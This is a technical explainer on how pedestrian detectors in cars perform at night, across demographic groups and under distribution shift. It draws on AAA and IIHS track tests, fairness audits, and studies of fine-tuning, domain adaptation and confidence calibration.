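The camera's height affects how much people in a crowd overlap in the image. People standing one behind another overlap almost completely when seen from a car, but two people a metre apart do not overlap at all when seen from directly overhead, though they appear small and mostly as heads and shoulders. A crowd too dense for detection from street level may therefore be manageable from a rooftop, provided the detector was trained on rooftop images.

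### From a detection to a stopped car

In a production car, a detection is only the first step towards braking. A tracker links detections across frames and may combine them with radar signals. Another program then estimates whether the pedestrian's path will cross the car's, and decides whether to warn the driver or brake. A car travelling at 40 km/h (25 mph) covers 11.1 metres a second. Once it starts braking, it needs 6.3 metres to stop, even at a deceleration of 1 *g*, about the limit on dry asphalt.

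A miss rate measured on single images does not translate into a collision rate, because a car's camera records many images of a pedestrian before the car must brake. If a car travelling at 40 km/h has to start braking 9 metres from a pedestrian, it takes about 1.4 seconds to reach that point from 25 metres away. A camera recording 30 images a second takes about 43 images in that time. If misses were random, a detector that found the pedestrian in half of those images would give the tracker plenty of detections. But misses are rarely random. A detector that misses dark clothing against a dark hedge in one image will probably miss it in the next, so the extra images add little.

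Track tests measure the whole system, including the detector, the tracker and the braking program. If a car hits a dummy at full speed with no warning, the detector may have missed it, or the tracker or braking program may have rejected a correct detection as a likely false alarm. A successful result may also come from radar rather than the camera. Three Volkswagen models in an American night test used radar alone, so the testers reused the cars' daytime results.

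### AAA's night tests in 2019 and 2025

AAA, the American motoring association, published an early set of such tests in *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). The test cars were a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, all from the 2019 model year. When an adult dummy crossed the road by day, they avoided a collision in 40% of runs at 20 mph. At 30 mph, only one car avoided the dummy at all, in two runs out of five. When a child dummy came out from between two parked cars, the test cars hit it in 89% of runs at 20 mph and in every run at 30 mph. This was a physical test of occlusion, though the dummy's size may have contributed to the poor result.

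At night, AAA drove the cars at 25 mph with low-beam headlights. In all 16 runs, the cars hit the dummy at about full speed without warning the driver or braking. AAA had no daytime runs at 25 mph, but in daylight some runs ended without a collision at both a lower and a higher speed.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the night test with newer versions of the same four models and added daytime runs at the same speed. An adult dummy crossed a dry, unlit road at walking pace. The driver released the accelerator within half a second of any warning but did not brake. In some runs, the dummy wore the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that American road workers use. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

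| Car | 2019 model, night | Newer model, day | Newer model, night | Newer model, night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

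Six years of development raised the share of night collisions avoided from zero to 60%. The Camry shows that a production car can handle this scene as well in the dark as by day. The Accord and the Malibu had perfect daytime results but hit the dummy in most of their night runs, so daytime results did not predict which cars would do well at night.

A collision does not prove that the detector missed the pedestrian, as the records of individual runs show. In the five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned its driver every time, at 24 to 27 metres, but never braked automatically. In three runs it stopped just short of the dummy or let it pass, because an electric car slows down when the driver releases the accelerator. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The car had detected the dummy in all five runs, so the failure came after detection.

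At night, with ordinary clothing, the four cars hit the dummy eight times. In five of those collisions, the car warned the driver and braked, but too late or too weakly. In the other three, the car did not react at all, and these are the most likely cases of a missed detection. Late detection probably explains some of the five. The Malibu's warnings came at 17 to 20 metres by day, but at 9 to 15 metres at night. How hard the car braked also mattered. In two night runs, the Malibu began to brake 8.8 and 8.9 metres from the dummy. In one it stopped with 1.2 metres to spare, and in the other it braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h.

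High-visibility clothing made almost no difference to the total, but it had opposite effects on different cars. The Malibu did better with it, while the Accord went from reacting in three of five runs with ordinary clothing to reacting in none. With only five runs per condition, chance could explain the Accord's change. If clothing had no effect on the Accord, all three reactions would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. A car that avoids the dummy 45% of the time would still hit it in all five runs about one time in twenty. AAA's result for the Accord would be only suggestive on its own, but another laboratory found a similar failure in a different Honda.

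### Reflective clothing and street lighting

That laboratory belongs to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the dummy's clothing and the light on the crossing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2% (a single trial).

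IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped before reaching the dummy. The table covers the Honda and the Mazda with low beams. American federal guidance recommends 20 lux for a crossing.

| Clothing | Honda: no light / 10 lux / 20 lux | Mazda: no light / 10 lux / 20 lux |
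|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The cars performed worst when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people conspicuous. The strips reflect headlight beams back towards the car, and on moving arms and legs they form a pattern that human drivers quickly recognise as a person walking. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy wearing them. The Forester stopped in time in every trial except one with the strips, when it slowed by 82% before hitting the dummy.

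Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' sensors may capture too little information, or that their detection algorithms may be too brittle for the ways people look at night. Some of the results support the second explanation. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black but by only 32% for one in white, although white cloth reflects far more light into the camera. A shortage of light cannot explain the difference, though the white clothes might have blended into a bright background. The strips may also have broken up the body outline that the software was trained to detect, or glare from them may have overloaded the sensor. The tests do not show which of these explanations is correct.

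Good headlights do not ensure that a system performs well in the dark. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes earlier research tests in which the two worst performers with low beams both had headlights that IIHS rated good. A Toyota C-HR did better than all the others with low beams, even when it had poor headlights. More light can still help some cars. With the dummy in black on an unlit road, switching to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from zero to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

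The Honda CR-V had previously earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the standard night test that IIHS introduced in 2022. In that test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and the score combines runs with high and low beams. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), cars approach at 12 and 25 mph when the dummy is crossing the road, and at 25 and 37 mph when it is walking along the edge of the lane, all in ambient light below 1 lux. Of the first 23 vehicles, 19 earned one of the top two ratings by day and 11 did so at night. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed with both beams.

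The standard test agreed with AAA's later results at the extremes, giving the 2022 Camry the top night rating and the 2022 Malibu no credit. The 2022 Accord had an "advanced" rating, but most cars at that level performed poorly with low beams, the only setting AAA used. A rating, like a detector's score, therefore predicts performance best in conditions close to those of the test.

Crash statistics are consistent with the track tests. IIHS reports that automatic braking for pedestrians has reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has had a negligible effect on dark roads. These figures depend on drivers' behavior as well as the cars', and they come mostly from older systems than those that performed best on the track.

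### Vans and pickups in 2026

In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first ratings of cargo vans and heavy pickups, using the same pedestrian test as for passenger cars. Of 11 vehicles, two earned the top rating of good, three were acceptable, four were marginal, and two were poor because they had no automatic braking. The marginal vehicles failed to slow enough in most night trials with an adult dummy. Some vehicles did substantially worse with low beams. Others did worse at the lowest speed than at higher ones, which is hard to explain by stopping distance.

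Several of these vehicles had more trouble with a child dummy in daylight than with an adult dummy at night. In some runs, the system detected the child dummy at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle approached. IIHS suspects that the vehicles' shape is the cause, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror, behind a tall front end. Suppose a camera is 2 metres above the ground and 2 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 1.4 metres high. The bonnet then hides the lower half of a child 1.1 metres tall who stands 2.8 metres ahead, and the whole child at 1 metre. A detector that performed well on images from an ordinary car could therefore fail in such a van, even in full daylight.

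## Differences between groups of people

On the test track, several vans had more trouble with child dummies than with adult ones, perhaps because of the vans' shape. Detectors themselves also find real children harder to detect than adults. To audit a detector for such differences, researchers label the people in a test set by age, sex or another attribute, run the detector, and compare its miss rates for the groups. The gap is the difference between two miss rates, in percentage points. Audits rarely compare false alarms, because a false box contains no person and so belongs to no group.

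The size of each group limits how precisely an audit can measure a gap. If a detector misses a share *m*₁ of *n*₁ people in one group and *m*₂ of *n*₂ in the other, then

standard error of the gap = √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)/*n*₁ + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)/*n*₂]

and the true gap usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. Most of the uncertainty tends to come from the smaller group.

A detector can also miss more members of one group simply because they appear more often at night, far away or behind parked cars. Careful auditors therefore repeat the comparison between groups using only people in similar light, of similar size in the image, or in full view.

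### Children and adults

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled 20,115 people as adults or children, and only 591 were children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults, with gaps ranging from 12.7 to 30.0 points. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 26.1% of the children and 5.2% of the adults. The standard error of that gap is 1.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

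The table gives miss rates by day and at night, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap between adults and children is 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, both larger than the overall gap of 20.1. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appear in night images, where the detectors did worse on both groups, so pooling day and night hides part of the gap. The night images contain only about 70 children, so the night gap is uncertain by about 11 points either way and could be wider than the day gap by chance.

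The average detection gap between adults and children was similar in rain (21.6 points) and in dry weather (21.3 points). Li and colleagues report that the gap was no longer statistically significant for three detectors in rainy images, but those images seem to contain only about 20 children, too few to confirm even some large gaps.

The most obvious reason detectors miss more children than adults is size. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected people both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a 1.1-metre child at 25 metres and a 1.7-metre adult at 39 metres both appear about 44 pixels high. Size would explain the gap if a detector missed such children and adults equally often. If it still missed more children, the cause might be their different proportions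 or a shortage of children in the training images.

The audit may also understate the problem on real streets, because it counts only people at least 50 pixels tall. With the same camera, it would count an adult up to 34 metres away but a child only up to 22 metres.

### Why darkness can widen a gap

During the day, the detectors missed men and women almost equally often. At night, their miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

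Darkness can widen the gap in miss rates between groups even if it lowers everyone's confidence score equally. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and by day the average man scores 2 standard deviations above the threshold for reporting a person, while the average woman scores 1.9 above it. The detector misses 2.3% of the men and 2.9% of the women. If darkness lowers every score by 1.5 standard deviations, it misses 30.9% of the men and 34.5% of the women. The gap grows from 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points because many more people score close to the threshold, where a small difference in score can determine whether they are detected.

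This effect cannot fully explain Li and colleagues' results. Faster R-CNN's miss rate for men rose only from 3.7% by day to 4.4% at night, while its miss rate for women rose from 3.6% to 6.1%. Something about the night images made women in particular harder to detect. Their clothes may have been closer in brightness to the background, or they may have been farther away or in darker places. The researchers did not match men and women on any of these factors, and the day and night images show different streets.

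Darkness reduces accuracy most for people who appear small in the image, so it should also widen the accuracy gap between children and adults. At the same distance, a 1.1-metre child covers about 42% as many pixels as a 1.7-metre adult. Averaging out noise over the whole body therefore gives a signal-to-noise ratio about 65% as high for the child.

Low contrast is also a plausible cause, but the evidence on it is weak. Li and colleagues sorted their images into three levels of contrast and found that the gap between children and adults was 18.1 points at the highest level, 21.1 at the middle level and 18.3 at the lowest. But they measured contrast over the whole image, not between each person and the background. An image with bright street lamps can therefore have high contrast even if a person in a dark coat is hard to see against a dark hedge.

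### Disagreement about skin tone

Studies disagree about which skin tone group detectors find more easily. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided people in BDD100K into a lighter and a darker group, using a scale based on how skin reacts to sunlight. It tested eight COCO-trained detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, all with boxes covering at least 10,000 pixels. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) tested a Faster R-CNN on photographs of 50,000 people whose skin tone had been rated by annotators on a ten-point scale. The table compares the results at two thresholds for the overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's.

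| Study and measure | Group | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, average precision | Lighter | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| | Darker | 91.4 | 55.9 |
| Gustafson and colleagues, recall (%) | Lightest tone | 98.4 | 85.0 |
| | Darkest tone | 96.5 | 80.4 |

Both gaps are much larger at the stricter limit, which requires two boxes of equal size to share 86% of their area. The detectors usually found darker-skinned people but placed the boxes less precisely. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who used the 0.5 limit, found almost no overall gap by skin tone. Three of the eight detectors they tested did have a significant gap, but these missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points.

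At the 0.5 overlap limit, Gustafson and colleagues' detector missed 3.5% of the people with the darkest skin tone and 1.6% of those with the lightest, a small gap in recall that can still matter. These figures count boxes at any confidence score, so the gap could be different at the confidence threshold used in practice.

Wilson and colleagues warn that their sample is small. By their cautious estimate, each score could be off by up to 17 points for the darker group and 8 for the lighter one. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors had the gap at the stricter limit, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap remained when the researchers left out partly hidden people. It reversed at night, but only 15 darker-skinned people appeared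 in the night images.

Labelling rules may account for part of the gap in box placement. According to Wilson and colleagues, BDD100K's boxes for people often include umbrellas and suitcases, while COCO's generally do not. A detector trained on COCO would draw smaller boxes than BDD100K's around anyone carrying luggage. If one group carried more luggage, it would score lower at the strict limit even if the detector found everyone. The gap at that limit was 9.5 points for a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and 6.3 for the same design trained on BDD100K, which fits this explanation but is far from proving it.

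In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues found higher detection accuracy for darker skin, the opposite of Gustafson and colleagues' result. Their dataset, FHIBE, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people who agreed to take part and described themselves. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in FACET. People are also nearer the centre of the picture in FHIBE than in FACET.

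Several other features also affected detection, including whether the person was lying down or hugging someone, the shape of the image, and how much of the body was visible. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images showing most of the body, Faster R-CNN no longer had a significant gap by skin tone, though the smaller sample also made any gap harder to confirm. Still, differences in how people were posed and photographed could explain why the two datasets disagree.

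Skin-tone labels are uncertain because the light in a photograph changes how skin looks. Wilson and colleagues found that even a single annotator labelled the same small images inconsistently, so they kept only large ones. Audits therefore tend to leave out distant and poorly lit people, whom detectors are most likely to miss. Random labelling errors also make a real gap in accuracy between groups look smaller, because they put some people in the wrong group.

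### Few training examples

A detector may do worse on a group because its training images show few people from that group, or because mistakes on a small group count for little in training. Wilson and colleagues tested the second possibility on BDD100K, whose labelled training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. They made each mistake on a darker-skinned person count three times as much, which does not add the variety that images of more people would. Average precision at the strict limit rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for the darker-skinned group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for the lighter-skinned group, so the gap narrowed by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs.

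Face detection provides stronger evidence that the mix of training images matters. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, and found that detectors performed notably worse on Black people's faces. Leaving Black people out of the training data widened the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Whole-body detectors rely on different features, so the effect may differ in size for them.

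Li and colleagues checked whether unbalanced data explained the difference in miss rates between children and adults by randomly removing up to 80% of the adults from the test images. The difference hardly changed, but this does not test whether unbalanced training data causes it. Removing people at random from a test set should not change the miss rate of those who remain, and the detectors' training data stayed the same.

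### Posture and newer detectors

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. It labelled posture and viewing angle, but not age, sex or skin tone. (It cites Wilson and colleagues for a 2.8-point gap by skin tone in low light, but that figure covers day and night together.) FHIBE contains only adults, so neither of these 2025 audits shows whether the child gap persists in current detectors.

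Accuracy still differs by posture. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together, most of whom were probably standing still, than for people whose legs were apart or bent. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for those with a bent elbow, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for those seen from behind. The side view matters most to a driver because people crossing the road are usually seen from the side.

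People's size in the image does not explain these differences. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted only people taller than 110 pixels, the average gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. Rarity does not explain the result for arms either, since about three quarters of the people had straight arms. A bent elbow may make the outline of a body more distinctive.

Newer detectors do not always have smaller gaps between groups. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv12-X had a miss rate 14.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, closed legs, while the older Cascade R-CNN had a gap of 2.1 points. Cascade R-CNN had been trained specifically on pedestrians, which probably helped. Further training can also narrow one gap while widening another. Training the smaller YOLOv12-S further on CityPersons reduced its leg-position gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, but increased its gap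 between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

### People rarely present in street datasets

Few driving datasets label wheelchair users separately, so an auditor usually has to relabel the images to calculate a miss rate for this group. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that an earlier collection of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids shows only indoor scenes. FHIBE's creators asked participants about disability but withheld individual answers to protect their privacy.

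For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the images. The best average precision was 72.2 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1 for people without aids and 14.0 for cane users. The detectors often found cane users but labelled them as ordinary pedestrians. This mistake lowers the score, but it would not stop a car from braking.

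The high score for wheelchair users is also weak evidence of safety. The volunteers were graduate students sharing three wheelchairs, and the training and test images show the same car park on the same day. A more useful test would take a detector trained on ordinary street images and measure how many real wheelchair users it misses. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on images from a new source, but its models classified types of wheelchair rather than detecting the people in them. They did well on clear images and worse under strong blur.

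The evidence on how well detectors find people who are crouching or lying down is mostly indirect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose. Crouching moves the legs out of their usual position, so a detector that relies on legs may miss a crouching person even in full view.

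People carrying things in front of them often bend their elbows, which made detection easier in the same audit. That result is weak evidence of how well detectors find someone with a sack across their shoulders or a bundle on their head, because these loads change the outline of the upper body.

The effect of regional dress on person detection is largely untested. Gustafson and colleagues labelled headscarves, hats and face masks, but they mainly compared person detection by skin tone, hair and gender presentation. A long robe hides the space between the legs, as standing with the feet together does, so it might raise the miss rate in a similar way. Researchers could check this by filming the same people on the same street in trousers and then in robes, by day and at night.

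## Experiments in recovering accuracy and warning of its loss

If more training restores a detector's accuracy, as it partly did for AegisBench's darkened images, the images held information that the detector had been failing to use.

Engineers can train a detector on altered images, fine-tune it on labelled images from the new place, adapt it using unlabelled images from there, or add another sensor. Only another sensor adds information that the camera did not record. Any of these methods can also reduce accuracy in the conditions where the detector used to work, so a fair test scores the detector in both the old and new conditions.

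### Training on altered images

The easiest repair is to alter the existing training images and keep their labels, which requires no images from the new place. Cygert and Czyżewski (2020), in *Toward Robust Pedestrian Detection With Data Augmentation*, trained Faster R-CNN on the daytime street scenes of CityPersons and tested it on EuroCity Persons. The ordinary version had a log-average miss rate of 25% by day and nearly twice that at night. For another version, they repainted a patch of each training image in the style of a random painting and also added noise to a patch. Its miss rate was 20% by day and 26% at night. Neither version had trained on night photographs, which means that much of the ordinary version's loss at night came from failing to use available information.

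The alterations have to be mild. When Cygert and Czyżewski added strong noise to the whole image instead of a patch, the miss rate on unaltered CityPersons images rose from 17.9% to 21.2%. Training for fog can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of detecting drones in the sky, reports better results in fog but a 9.1% loss in clear air.

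Training on real photographs of bad weather improves a detector more than training on altered ones. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) fine-tuned a large detector on clear photographs from ACDC, the Swiss street collection, together with bad-weather images from one of several sources. Its average precision over all object classes, in real bad weather and at night, was 33.3 with simple filters that imitate fog, rain, snow and darkness, 33.9 with images from a neural network that had learned weather from a driving simulator, and 39.1 with real bad-weather photographs. The real photographs also showed new streets and new people, whereas the altered ones repeated the clear scenes, so the gap is not due only to how realistic the weather looks. The detector did better in fog after training on real snow (51.4) than after training on real fog (44.6),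 so variety may matter more than matching the condition.

Training on synthetic fog may not improve a detector, even when the fog looks realistic to people. Viewers judged Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog more realistic than an older method's in 93% of 440 side-by-side comparisons. Mohamed and Huang then added such fog to 270,000 street images and trained detectors on the result. On 1,140 real photographs of foggy streets, these detectors had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.059 to 0.063, while one trained on the clear originals had 0.065.

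When a detector is moved to a new city, the images it first learned from matter as much as the alterations made to its training images. Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, entered a contest in which nobody could see the images from either the training city or the target city. Heavy alterations helped mainly when the detector had first been trained on COCO's everyday photographs. When it had first been trained on 40,000 traffic images from other places, light alterations worked better, and so did turning every image grey so that the detector could not rely on colour. Their best entry reached an mAP of 47.5, 24.3 points above the baseline, which shows how much accuracy a team can add without any local images. That gain also includes the effects of higher resolution and tuned settings, and the test images came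 partly from the training city.

### Fine-tuning on labelled local images

Fine-tuning continues a detector's training on a small labelled set from the new conditions. Mohamed and Huang used about 70% of their real fog photographs for this, roughly 800 images. A detector fine-tuned on them had an mAP of 0.255 on the remaining test photographs, about four times the score from training on 270,000 images with computed fog. The real photographs came from a different continent and camera than the computed fog images, so the detector was learning the place and the labelling rules as well as the weather.

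Computed images added little on top of the real ones. After fine-tuning, detectors that had first trained on the computed fog scored slightly lower (0.245 to 0.249) than the one that had not. The computed fog helped only when Mohamed and Huang made each training adjustment ten times larger, and then by at most 0.012. *UnrealEvent* (2026) reported a similar result with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Fine-tuning on 2,436 real recordings raised a simulator-trained detector's AP for pedestrians from 0.059 to 0.356, but a detector trained on the real recordings alone did about as well.

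Fine-tuning can greatly reduce accuracy in the old conditions, because training on new images rewards only accuracy on those images, and nothing stops it from overwriting what the network needed before. This failure is known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), fine-tuning on night scenes left a detector with an mAP of 35.3 at night but cut its daytime mAP by 7.5 points, to 28.8, a loss that testing only at night would have missed.

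A detector can be fine-tuned without forgetting much of what it learned before. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) reports a negligible loss on COCO after fine-tuning a YOLOv8 detector for a narrow new task. The usual precaution is to keep old images in the training data. Shapiro and colleagues always did this, and their detector's AP on clear photographs stayed between 31.7 and 32.3 whichever type of real weather images they added. Another option is to keep a separate detector for each condition and switch between them. In the day and night experiment, a program selected the right detector almost every time, but day and night are much easier to tell apart than two densities of fog.

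### Adaptation without labels

A user in a new city may not have time to label images, but unlabelled images are plentiful, and adaptation methods use them in two main ways. Some train the network to produce similar internal features for old and new images. Others use self-training, in which the detector's own predictions on the new images serve as labels, though sometimes a group of detectors supplies them.

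The gains are large on standard tests. Taylor and colleagues cite DA-Detect, a 2023 method that raised a detector's mAP on Cityscapes images with computer-generated fog from 23.4 to 42.3. A detector trained with full labels on the foggy images reached 45.6, so DA-Detect recovered about 85% of the loss without those labels. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) reports an mAP of 46.9 on the same kind of images for a newer method that needs neither those labels nor the original training images.

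But when Taylor and colleagues ran DA-Detect on real fog photographs from DAWN, its AP was 20.4, compared with 21.4 for the detector without adaptation. Its adaptation to computer-generated fog did not carry over to real fog. A fairer trial would adapt it to unlabelled photographs of real fog and test it on other photographs from the same place.

A detector trained on machine-made labels can become more accurate than the labels themselves if their errors are scattered. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), a group of detectors trained on data from cars labelled laser scans taken from a bicycle, and scored 63.9% mAP against human labels. All four detectors fine-tuned on these labels beat the group's score, both overall and for pedestrians and cyclists. A network trained on many similar people, most of them labelled, can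 learn to find those the labels missed. It cannot learn this way when the labels always miss the same kind of person, such as everyone in a long robe.

A user who adapts a detector still has to test it on labelled images from the old conditions, because success on new streets doesn't show that it still works on familiar ones. Pham and colleagues warn that when a detector adapts continuously while in use, noise in the labels it generates for itself can make it collapse.

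### Adding a sensor

When fog or darkness hides a person from a colour camera, the remedy is a different type of sensor. A thermal camera needs no visible light, radar measures reflected radio waves, and lidar times reflected laser pulses. Each has weaknesses. Warm surroundings can hide a person from a thermal camera. Fog weakens and scatters lidar pulses, and Mohamed and Huang note that this can also create false objects in the lidar data.

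The benefit of adding a second camera depends on whether both cameras miss the same people. Suppose a colour camera misses 40% of people at night and a thermal camera misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, a system that reports anyone either camera finds misses 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If parked vans hide 15% of the people from both cameras, the system misses at least 15%. Reporting every box from either camera also combines their false alarms, by day as well as by night. In the original conditions, such as a bright warm afternoon, the thermal camera may add few new people and many false alarms from warm bonnets and sunlit walls. Requiring both cameras to agree removes most of the false alarms but raises the miss rate above that of either camera alone.

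A new sensor also introduces a distribution shift. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* tested label-free adaptation from colour to thermal images and from thermal to colour, and its method added only about 2 points of mAP, so teams that add a thermal camera will probably need to label thermal images too.

### Why confidence can stay high

A detector that cannot keep its accuracy could at least warn its user, but its confidence scores are not a reliable warning. A score is computed from features in the image and does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. Suppose that 90% of the boxes with certain features contained a person in the training city, so the detector learned to give such boxes a score of 0.9. In a city where shops put mannequins on the pavement, only half of these boxes may contain a person, but the detector will still give them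 a score of 0.9.

Prior shift has the same effect even when people and objects look the same as before. A calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that the box contains a person. If people become ten times rarer relative to the objects that resemble them, the odds fall to 0.9 to one, and the true probability is 47%.

In 2024, Diet and colleagues measured how accuracy and calibration change together. They cropped single objects, such as a pedestrian or a truck, from BDD100K images and trained networks to classify them. They then tested the networks on images from other sources and on images with computer-generated weather effects. The table shows results for one network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and for an ensemble that averages the predictions of five separately trained copies. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its share of correct answers.

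| Test images | Accuracy, one network | Calibration error, one network | Accuracy, five networks | Calibration error, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 94.8% | 0.011 | 96.1% | 0.011 |
| German streets (KITTI) | 96.5% | 0.020 | 97.1% | 0.008 |
| Canadian winter weather | 92.8% | 0.010 | 95.7% | 0.008 |
| Unusual vehicles and postures | 89.5% | 0.057 | 91.3% | 0.044 |
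| Computed heavy fog | 83.0% | 0.033 | 84.2% | 0.024 |
| Computed heavy rain | 72.9% | 0.032 | 77.5% | 0.013 |

(The German, Canadian and unusual images have two classes instead of seven, which makes them easier.)

In heavy rain, accuracy fell by 22 points but the calibration error stayed at 0.032, so the network's average confidence must have dropped to about 76% or less. Low confidence was therefore a fair warning of lost accuracy in rain. It was a poorer warning for people sitting or bending and for unusual vehicles such as concrete mixers, where the calibration error was largest although accuracy was much higher than in rain. The ensemble did better on nearly every measure but needed five times as much computation. However, these networks only had to name an object that was certain to be in the picture, so the experiment does not cover people whom a detector fails to detect at all.

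A detector's confidence scores can also be too low. Cygert and Czyżewski's ordinary pedestrian detector had a calibration error of 0.147 by day and 0.199 at night, when its confident detections were right more often than their scores implied. Training with painted patches kept the error almost the same by day and at night.

With labelled local images, an engineer can correct a detector's confidence scores by fitting a curve that converts each score into the observed share of correct boxes at that score. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such a curve cut the calibration error on foggy Cityscapes images from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still reduced accuracy.

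### Estimating accuracy without local labels

The simplest estimate of a detector's accuracy in a new place is its average confidence score. Suppose 100 people are in view and the detector draws 40 boxes, all correct, with an average score of 0.85. The estimate is 85%, but recall is 40%. At best, the average estimates precision, because it leaves out people the detector missed. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates of this type for radar tend to be too high under distribution shift.

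*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the detector's output. A detector produces many overlapping boxes around each possible person before it removes duplicates. If a high-confidence final box has many other high-confidence boxes around it, the detection is probably right. If a low-confidence final box has overlapping boxes that all sit in the same spot, the detector has probably marked something that is not a person. Yoo and colleagues turn these two patterns into two numbers for each set of images. They calculate the numbers for labelled datasets degraded with noise, blur, fog and other effects, fit a linear formula that predicts mAP from them, and apply the formula to unlabelled images.

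Tests of the method used four detectors trained on CrowdHuman and nine datasets containing pedestrians, with accuracy on each dataset predicted from the other eight. The root-mean-square error was 3.6 points of mAP, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. A detector with a true mAP of 30 could easily be estimated at 25 or 35. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy but not to choose between two good detectors. The errors also grew as the degradation became more severe, which is when users most need a reliable estimate.

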